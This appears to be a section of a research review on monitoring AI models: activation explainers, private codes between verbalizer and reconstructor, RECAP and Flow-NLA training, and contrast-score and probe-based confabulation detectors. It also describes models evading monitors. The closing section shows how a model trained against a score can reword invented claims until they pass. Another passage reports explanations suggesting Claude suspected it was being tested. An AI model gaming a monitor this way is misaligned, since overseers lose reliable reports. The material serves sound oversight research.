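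Repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbalizer writes all ten explanations. It may repeat a claim because the activations share some information or because it makes that claim about many texts. Counting how often the claim appears in explanations of unrelated texts would help distinguish these causes, as swapping models did for "book" in the Taboo tests.

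### Flipping claims in a released verbalizer

Dingeto tested a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B on web text. Its explanations had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, but hardly any of their 1,517 specific claims affected the score. The score dropped by more than 0.02 for 4.2% of the claims, by more than 0.05 for 2.1% and by more than 0.10 for 1.6%.

These percentages are lower bounds, because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the reconstruction score recovered that topic only 28% of the time. An explanation may also convey the same fact in several phrases, so flipping one changes little. And if a claim is already false, flipping it only replaces one error with another. In a separate experiment, Dingeto found that about 75% of the claims in randomly sampled explanations were false.

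Bad edits can make a claim seem to matter when it doesn't. When one language model wrote the edits, only 68.4% of them changed the intended claim and nothing else. Most of the others rewrote too much, which made the share of claims that seemed to matter about seven times as large. Dingeto therefore used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time. Replacing a claim's words with neutral filler gave almost the same verdicts (AUROC 0.997) and doesn't require a second model to write edits.

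If so few details matter, something else must account for the score of 0.84. Dingeto changed whole explanations to find out what:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The score changes little with rewording but drops when the subject matter is removed, so most of it comes from the general topic. Many of the details may not have been in the activation, in which case the verbalizer presumably filled them in. After correction for guessing, simple classifiers recovered only about 6% of specific facts from a single activation, compared with 18% for the general meaning.

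Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether true claims give better reconstructions than false ones, again with Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, the actual explanation was compared with explanations of other conversations, and it gave the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When it was compared with a copy that differed in one claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", the original gave the better reconstruction only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47.1% to 72.8%).

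A false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, and an explanation of another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees. Rewording an explanation therefore worsened the reconstruction far more than making one of its claims false, which is why this test is so hard.

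However, 60.2% may understate the reconstructor's accuracy, because Denamganaï assumes that the original claims are true. If only a quarter of them were, as Dingeto's 75% would suggest, most of the comparisons were between two false claims. A reconstructor that always chose a true claim over a false one, and picked at random between two false ones, would then choose the original 62.5% of the time, about what Denamganaï found. The experiment shows that a monitor can't rely on the reconstructor to choose between such explanations, but it doesn't show how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

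### False wording that the reconstruction relies on

To know exactly which claims were true, Dingeto generated simple stories from templates and trained small models on them. Each story has a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and something that the character finds. The activation comes from a point between the object and the activity, so it can't contain the last two details. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The verbalizer described it as a story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror, and the explanation had a reconstruction score of 0.94. The flip test gave these drops:

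| Claim | True | Drop when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | no | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | no | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | no | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | no | 0.00 |

The only true claim barely affects the reconstruction, while three of the false ones affect it strongly. How much a claim affects the reconstruction therefore doesn't show whether it is true.

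This can happen because the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together. If the verbalizer often writes "market" for a certain kind of activation, the reconstructor can learn that association, whatever the word means in English. Dingeto calls such wording a private code. These codes developed in all five runs of ordinary training. For the affected details, the share of claims that the reconstruction relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

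Dingeto then repeated the flip tests with a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. For the details with codes, the share of claims that mattered fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had mattered before still did, so a weaker reconstructor alone doesn't explain the fall. A claim that matters with only one reconstructor is probably part of a code.

The released autoencoder that Denamganaï tested shows less sign of such codes. When an outside model rewrote 60 explanations without changing their meaning, the median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as an explanation of a different conversation would. This suggests that ordinary wording rarely carries a code, but a rewrite that keeps a false name also keeps any code attached to that name. About 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction more than 25% of that distance, and Denamganaï couldn't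 tell from the text which ones would. Using a second reconstructor, as Dingeto did, would be a better test.

Dingeto also tried rewarding the released verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction relied on. The reward went up, but the flip test found no more such claims than before. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted as a claim.

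### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model instead of the explainer. During the target model's training, small linear predictors try to read chosen content from its activations, such as whether a particular word occurred recently. The training loss becomes

L = (loss for predicting the next token) + w · (loss for reading the chosen content),

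where w sets how much the second task counts. This gives the model a reason to store the content in a form that a simple probe can read. Dingeto checks the result with newly trained probes, because the original predictors could have adapted to the model in the same way that a reconstructor adapts to a verbalizer.

In the template stories, RECAP raised the loss for predicting the next token by only 0.001 nats. New verbalizers then stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. The effect was smaller on Pythia-160M, a pre-trained model with 160 million parameters, for which the chosen content was the presence of 64 common words:

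| | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the explanations that occurred in the recent text | 6% | 44% |
| Words that the reconstruction relied on (drop above 0.02) | 48% | 78% |
| AUROC of a separate probe for telling true claims from false ones | 0.823 | 0.965 |

More than half of the stated words were still false, and the reconstruction relied on many of them. The probe is therefore a better monitor than the explanation or its reconstruction score, because it reads the activation directly and checks whether a claim's content is there. The reconstruction score can also be gamed, so it shouldn't be used as evidence of truth when someone has a reason to mislead.

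RECAP has several drawbacks. With 64 words, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.010 nats, which is within the margin of error, but with 512 words it rose by 0.14 to 0.20. When Dingeto continued training without the predictors, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, but using them at every tenth step preserved most of it. The benefit also didn't extend to words outside the chosen set, where the probe's AUROC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. A developer would have to decide during training which claims a monitor will later need to check.

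### More information and more unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues measured how the information in explanations and their support in the text change during training. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and tested them on pairs of closely related texts that give different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" A judge model answers from an explanation alone, without the text, and the score is

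log [p(right answer | matching explanation) / p(right answer | explanation of the related text)].

This has the same form as a contrast score, with the explanation as the source and a related explanation as its replacement. An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero.

The average score over 658 pairs was between 0.6 and 1.1 nats after the first stage of training, when the verbalizer learns from summaries. It rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within a few hundred updates of the second stage, which rewards reconstruction. Most of the increase came from related explanations making the right answer less likely, rather than matching explanations making it more likely. This is partly because the scale is logarithmic. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess between two answers, so a matching explanation can add at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while a misleading one can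 subtract any amount. Later in training, the matching explanations added 0.31 to 0.49 nats, enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to between 0.68 and 0.82.

Another judge compared each claim with the text before the activation. The share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support rose during training, and the share of each explanation taken up by such claims rose by up to 11 percentage points. An index combining unsupported claims with writing faults correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. The increase in unsupported claims differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, perhaps because the models and judges were different.

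The four released autoencoders that Lek and colleagues tested also combined useful information with many unsupported claims. In the last column, the judge had to pick the text's true continuation out of ten, using only the explanation:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Tokens in such claims (%) | Right continuation chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 | 98.0 |
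| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 55.4 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 56.9 | 99.0 |

An explanation can be informative and wrong. For example, one text gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly describes a sentence about someone's real name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames resemble "Grizzell", so the activation may have influenced even the invented names. If so, these names could have high contrast scores, like the invented medal.

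### Changing the reward or the first stage of training

Ordinary reconstruction training doesn't reward all of the information in an explanation. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best single guess has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

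The alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove the noise using the explanation. If the noisy vector points roughly between right and up, the word "horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstructor can recover the original direction more accurately. The reward combines the errors at many noise levels. In this example, the explanation increases the expected reward by about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the information gained by reducing four equally likely directions to two.

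Lek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same target models. Classification covers properties of the text such as its topic or tense, and behaviour means predicting whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification:

| Target model and training | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Classification accuracy (%) | Behaviour, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 83.7 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
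| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9 | 80.3 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 77.8 | 84.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 81.3 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points without making the explanations much less informative, but most claims remained unsupported. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either, so it isn't clear why it helps. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the drop.

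Flow-NLA kept the share of unsupported claims close to or below its level after the first stage of training, which means much of the confabulation was present before any reward for reconstruction. In July 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested the influence of the first stage by training two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one whose first stage used deliberately implausible descriptions. According to Denamganaï, the two explained almost the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68. But a judge model rated 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims as plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

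The second stage lowered the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6% for the autoencoder with normal initial training, and raised it from 0.08% to 0.7% for the one with implausible initial training. Zhang and Turner didn't validate the judge these percentages depend on, but a strict judge alone would not explain a tenfold difference between autoencoders that reconstruct about equally well. Reconstruction quality is therefore weak evidence of how many of an explanation's claims are true.

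### Claims about the model's computation

Nearly all of these tests count a claim as true if it agrees with the text the target model was processing. Lek and colleagues' judge leaves out claims about hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their findings on confabulation to claims about the input. Anyone can read the conversation to check whether a user mentioned trademarks, so an activation explainer would be more useful for claims about what the model believes or plans. These studies don't measure how often such claims are right.

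Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't test some of the claims in an explanation. Suppose an explanation says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

A better test is to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. In an earlier experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

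Researchers can use an edited explanation to change a model's activation. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In a similar test, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered a poem's rhyme about half the time.

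Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words correspond to something that affects the output. They object that that something could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards even numbers, and all three would respond to the same change. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the reward information matters, but not the more specific claim that the model holds a belief about it.

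A claim can also correctly describe what an activation contains but be wrong about how it affects the model's behaviour. In Dingeto's experiments with RECAP, probes could read the chosen content reliably, but replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour. An explanation that gave this content as the reason for the model's output would agree with the probe but still be wrong.

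## What a monitor built on the score would need

Most of the evidence on the contrast score comes from texts that researchers collected and labelled in advance. A monitor has to judge new answers as a model produces them, without labels and with a reasonable amount of computation. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) tested something close to such a monitor and compared it with several alternatives on the same sentences.

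### The procedure

For an answer written from a document, the monitor would work like this:

1. While the model writes, a program saves the question, the document exactly as the model received it, the answer's tokens and each token's log-probability. It should save the probabilities before any sampling settings change them, because a low temperature, for example, makes likely tokens look even more likely.
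2. The program runs the degraded pass on the same question and answer. The model doesn't write anything new in this pass. It only computes a probability for each token already in the answer.
3. The program subtracts to get the contrast scores, divides the answer into claims or sentences, and pools the token scores in each one.
4. It compares each pooled score with a threshold.
5. If a score is too low, it marks the claim for the reader, withholds the answer or sends the claim to a human reviewer.

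Bouke averages the token scores in each sentence. This can hide one invented detail in a long sentence, but it works better than averaging over the whole answer. On RAGTruth, with a 14-billion-parameter model running both passes, scoring sentences separately gave an AUROC of 0.745, while giving every sentence its answer's average gave 0.690. For ranking whole answers, the lowest sentence score also did better than the average (0.814 against 0.736), although this advantage wasn't significant with smaller models or on RAGBench, a collection of mostly short answers to questions.

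Replacing the contrast score with the Jensen–Shannon divergence made detection worse. Two versions of the divergence scored 0.65 and 0.61, below the 0.66 of perplexity, which needs no degraded pass. One likely reason is that the divergence ignores which word the model wrote.

### Passes, delay and access

Scoring a finished answer is much faster than writing one, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. The amount of computation depends on how the monitor degrades the source. With a document of 1,500 tokens, a question of 50 and an answer of 200, the full pass covers 1,750 tokens. The degraded pass covers only 250 if the monitor deletes the document, but 1,750 if it substitutes another document of the same length.

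A monitor can also look for the part of the document that supports a sentence. Bouke splits the document into five chunks and runs five more passes, each with one chunk missing. In this example, they would add about 7,250 tokens. The monitor can then show the reader the chunk whose removal lowered the sentence's probability most. Three annotators checked these chunks for 120 supported sentences and judged that 58% fully supported the sentence and another 24.5% partly did. The method can fail when a document states a fact twice, because removing either chunk leaves the other in place. The extra passes improve detection only slightly. A classifier trained on measurements from all seven passes reached 0.763, compared with 0.745 for the contrast score alone.

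If the monitor waits for the complete answer, it adds a short delay, but a user reading the text as it appears may already have seen a false claim. To warn sooner, the monitor has to run the degraded pass alongside the full one, token by token, as a contrastive decoder does. Even then, it can't score a claim until the model has finished writing it.

The monitor also needs the probability of every written token in both passes, but a hosted model may return only text. In that case, another model can run both passes, as in CORTEX. Bouke tested six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which had written the answers. Their AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.717 to 0.745, so a small model is enough. However, a score computed by another model can't show what the writing model relied on.

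No such workaround exists for activation explainers. The monitor needs the target model's activations and the explainer's probabilities, so outsiders can build one only for open-weight models. The contrast would add little time to each explanation, however, because the explainer writes its text one token at a time, whereas the replay takes a single parallel pass.

### How many warnings would be right

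Most claims in a typical answer are supported, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are confabulated, and the monitor catches 80% of these but also flags 20% of the supported claims:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All claims | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

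Only 40 of the 230 flags are right, or 17%. In general, if b is the share of claims that are confabulated, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = b·r / [b·r + (1 − b)·f].

For half of the flags to be right with the same b and r, f would have to fall from 20% to about 4%.

Whether 17% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged claim. A reviewer who checks the 230 flagged claims finds 40 of the 50 confabulations, whereas checking 230 claims at random would find about 12, so the monitor is useful for deciding what to check first. Deleting every flagged claim would remove 190 supported claims along with the 40 confabulations. Withholding every answer that contains a flag would be worse, because an answer with ten supported claims has an 89% chance of at least one false alarm if false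 alarms are independent. Bouke also recommends using the score to prioritize human review and advises against blocking text automatically.

The detector in this example also performs better than the contrast score has so far. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC would be 0.88. With Bouke's AUROC of 0.745, under the same assumptions, a monitor that caught 80% of the confabulated claims would wrongly flag about 46% of the supported ones, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

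These estimates depend on the labels. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators left many hallucinated spans unmarked, so a detector that finds them is counted as wrong. If 20 of the 190 false alarms were really confabulations, 26% of the flags would be right instead of 17%. But the unflagged claims would probably include unmarked confabulations too, so the monitor could also be missing more than the test counted.

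### Setting the threshold

The contrast score has no fixed scale, so a threshold that works in one setting may fail in another. A larger model can guess more facts without the document, which lowers the scores of supported claims. Tasks also differ in how much of the answer has to come from the document. The score also depends on how the source is degraded. Suppose that, when a random document replaces the real one, a supported year scores 3.0 and an invented one 0.5, so a threshold of 1 separates them. If deleting the document instead makes every year ten times less likely than it was with the random document, both scores rise by 2.3 and the same threshold flags neither.

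Bouke therefore sets the threshold on labelled examples from each benchmark. But a well-chosen threshold can't make up for a weak score. The AUROC was 0.700 on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries, and 0.603 on RAGBench. Many of the RAGBench answers resemble the Berlin case, because a model can give them from memory. Bouke also cut documents to 1,800 tokens, which affected about a quarter of the RAGBench cases. A sentence supported by the original document could score low if the cut removed its evidence.

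An operator may want a guarantee that the monitor misses few confabulations. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) sets thresholds for other detectors to provide this, and a similar method would work for the contrast score. The operator would take 100 claims known to be confabulated, find the fifth-highest contrast score among them, and flag every new claim that scores no higher. The monitor would miss a new confabulated claim only if its score ranked in the top five of all 101, which has a probability of 5/101, or just under 5%.

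This guarantee holds only while new claims resemble the labelled ones. It also requires a lot of labelling. If one claim in twenty is confabulated, finding 100 confabulated claims means labelling about 2,000. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either. With an AUROC of 0.745 and the same assumption of normal distributions, catching 95% of confabulated claims would mean flagging about 76% of supported ones.

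### Checking claims against the document

A more direct approach is to give a model the document and the claim and have it judge whether one supports the other. Bouke tested several such checkers. The simplest was an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to check consistency with a source, and the judge was a 14-billion-parameter language model prompted about each sentence. These were the AUROCs, using the best version of each checker:

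| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast score | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Trained classifier using contrasts, perplexity and length | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The contrast score's main advantage over the judge is that it takes less computation. With the smallest model running the two passes, it needed about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, roughly one forty-seventh of the judge's total. MiniCheck used more operations than the contrast score, 717 billion, but it reached 0.831, compared with 0.717 for the contrast score on that small model. The contrast score doesn't need a checker trained on labelled data, which could matter for unusual kinds of document where an existing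 checker might do badly. But the operator would still need labelled examples to set the threshold.

Adding contrast measurements to a checker helps only when the checker is weak. They raised the entailment model's AUROC from 0.721 to 0.793 and also helped AlignScore and MiniCheck when those models read the document one chunk at a time. They made no difference to MiniCheck when it read the whole document (0.831 against 0.832) and didn't improve the judge (0.853 against 0.844). A good checker apparently already captures most of the useful information in the contrast.

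Two of Bouke's results support the score, although both come from the trained classifier, which also uses perplexity and length. First, the classifier worked within each of RAGTruth's tasks, with AUROCs of 0.775 for summaries, 0.736 for business overviews and 0.800 for questions, so differences between tasks can't explain its overall result, though they might explain LUMINA's. However, the sample is small, with only 37 unsupported sentences among the summaries.

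Second, it detected contradictions about as well as additions (0.777 and 0.770), which is surprising because a wrong claim built from the document's own words should score high. But a model can also contradict the document by ignoring it, and a wrong year written that way will have a low or negative score. Such cases may be common in RAGTruth, or the surrounding words may also help with detection.

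### Answers from memory

When a model answers from memory, the monitor has no source to remove. Deleting the question instead would mostly test whether the answer is on topic. Other methods can still detect errors in these answers.

One method is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers give 1932 and three give 1931, the entropy is 0.61 nats. If all ten agree, it is zero. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to write every answer in full. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note that agreement-based methods struggle with subtle factual errors and depend heavily on how the samples are drawn. These methods also fail when the model makes the same mistake every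 time, including when it consistently misreads a document.

Probes avoid the extra answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to recognize invented names, dates and citations. The activations come from the pass that writes the answer, so the probe adds almost no computation and can raise a warning while the model is still writing. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by searching the web to check each entity. When the researchers tested this labeling by planting errors in text, it found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

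A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and a version that also trained small additions to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from nonlinear probes. These figures can't be compared directly with Bouke's because the texts, labels and definition of an error differ. Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated if web evidence doesn't support it, and their method doesn't specifically look for contradictions of a supplied document.

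Probes face the same base-rate problem. The best probe caught 72% of invented entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 entities were invented, it would catch 36 and raise 95 false alarms, so 27% of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues also tested a monitor whose warnings make the model stop and say that it doesn't know. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B without the monitor attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. The monitor raised accuracy on the questions that the model still answered, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production.

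Another option is a separate model that reads the text and scores every token. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical solutions that four other models had marked for errors. On incorrect solutions to one set of problems, the largest detector found the wrong tokens with an F1 score of 65%, compared with 49% for the same model before this training. On correct solutions, it left an average of 98.7% of tokens unflagged, which still means six or seven flagged tokens in a solution of 500. The detector needs neither a source nor the writing model's probabilities, but it was built to find errors in reasoning, and its main tests share no benchmark with those of the contrast score.

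### Monitors in use

No published account appears to describe a production monitor that uses the contrast score, whether for documents, images or activations. The closest tools in practical use translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and a monitor that reads only text would miss any reasoning left unwritten.

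Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article published alongside the research by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, explains how the company uses natural-language explanations of a model's activations, including in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Because the explanations sometimes invent details, Anthropic's researchers looked for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims, and tried to confirm their findings by other methods. Writing hundreds of tokens for every activation also made it impractical to cover each token of a long transcript or to monitor training on a large scale.

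In one analysis, the explanations suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Such a comparison can be informative even if many individual explanations are wrong, provided that false claims of suspicion are equally common in both settings. They may be more common on the benchmark, because the explainer can also recognize benchmark problems. Comparing Claude's activation with one from a different model reading the same problem could help. If both made the claim of suspicion equally likely, the claim would probably reflect the text rather than anything particular to Claude.

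This kind of uncertainty extends beyond explainers. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Training against the score

A developer might also train a model to produce answers with high contrast scores. Furumai and colleagues suggest that signals like those in CORTEX could serve as training rewards. This might reduce confabulation, but it would also make the score weaker evidence that a claim is supported, because a model can raise the score without making its claims better supported.

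If the same model runs both passes, it can learn to give low probabilities whenever the document is missing. Lowering the degraded-pass probability of an invented year from 0.02 to 0.0002 raises its score by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, without making the year any better supported. Using a frozen model for both passes would prevent this, but the model being monitored could still learn to tie its inventions to the document's topic, like the medal for an engineer whom the document praises. Bouke acknowledges that someone could evade the detector this way but argues that borrowing from a passage also pulls a sentence towards being supported by it. The medal, however, fits the document's praise and is still unsupported. The model might also leave out correct but predictable facts, such as Berlin being the capital of Germany, because they score low.

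Suppose again that a model makes 50 confabulated claims and the monitor catches 40. After training against the score, the model drops 20 of those 40 and rewords the other 20 until they pass. The answers have improved, with 30 confabulated claims instead of 50. But the monitor now catches none of them, so a developer who counted flags would conclude the problem had disappeared.

The same can happen with any detector used as a reward, including a document checker, and Dingeto saw a similar effect when rewarding claims that a reconstruction relied on. To find out whether confabulation has really fallen, the developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as fresh human labels. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers carries a milder form of this risk, even without training, because the mistakes that remain tend to be ones the score can't detect.
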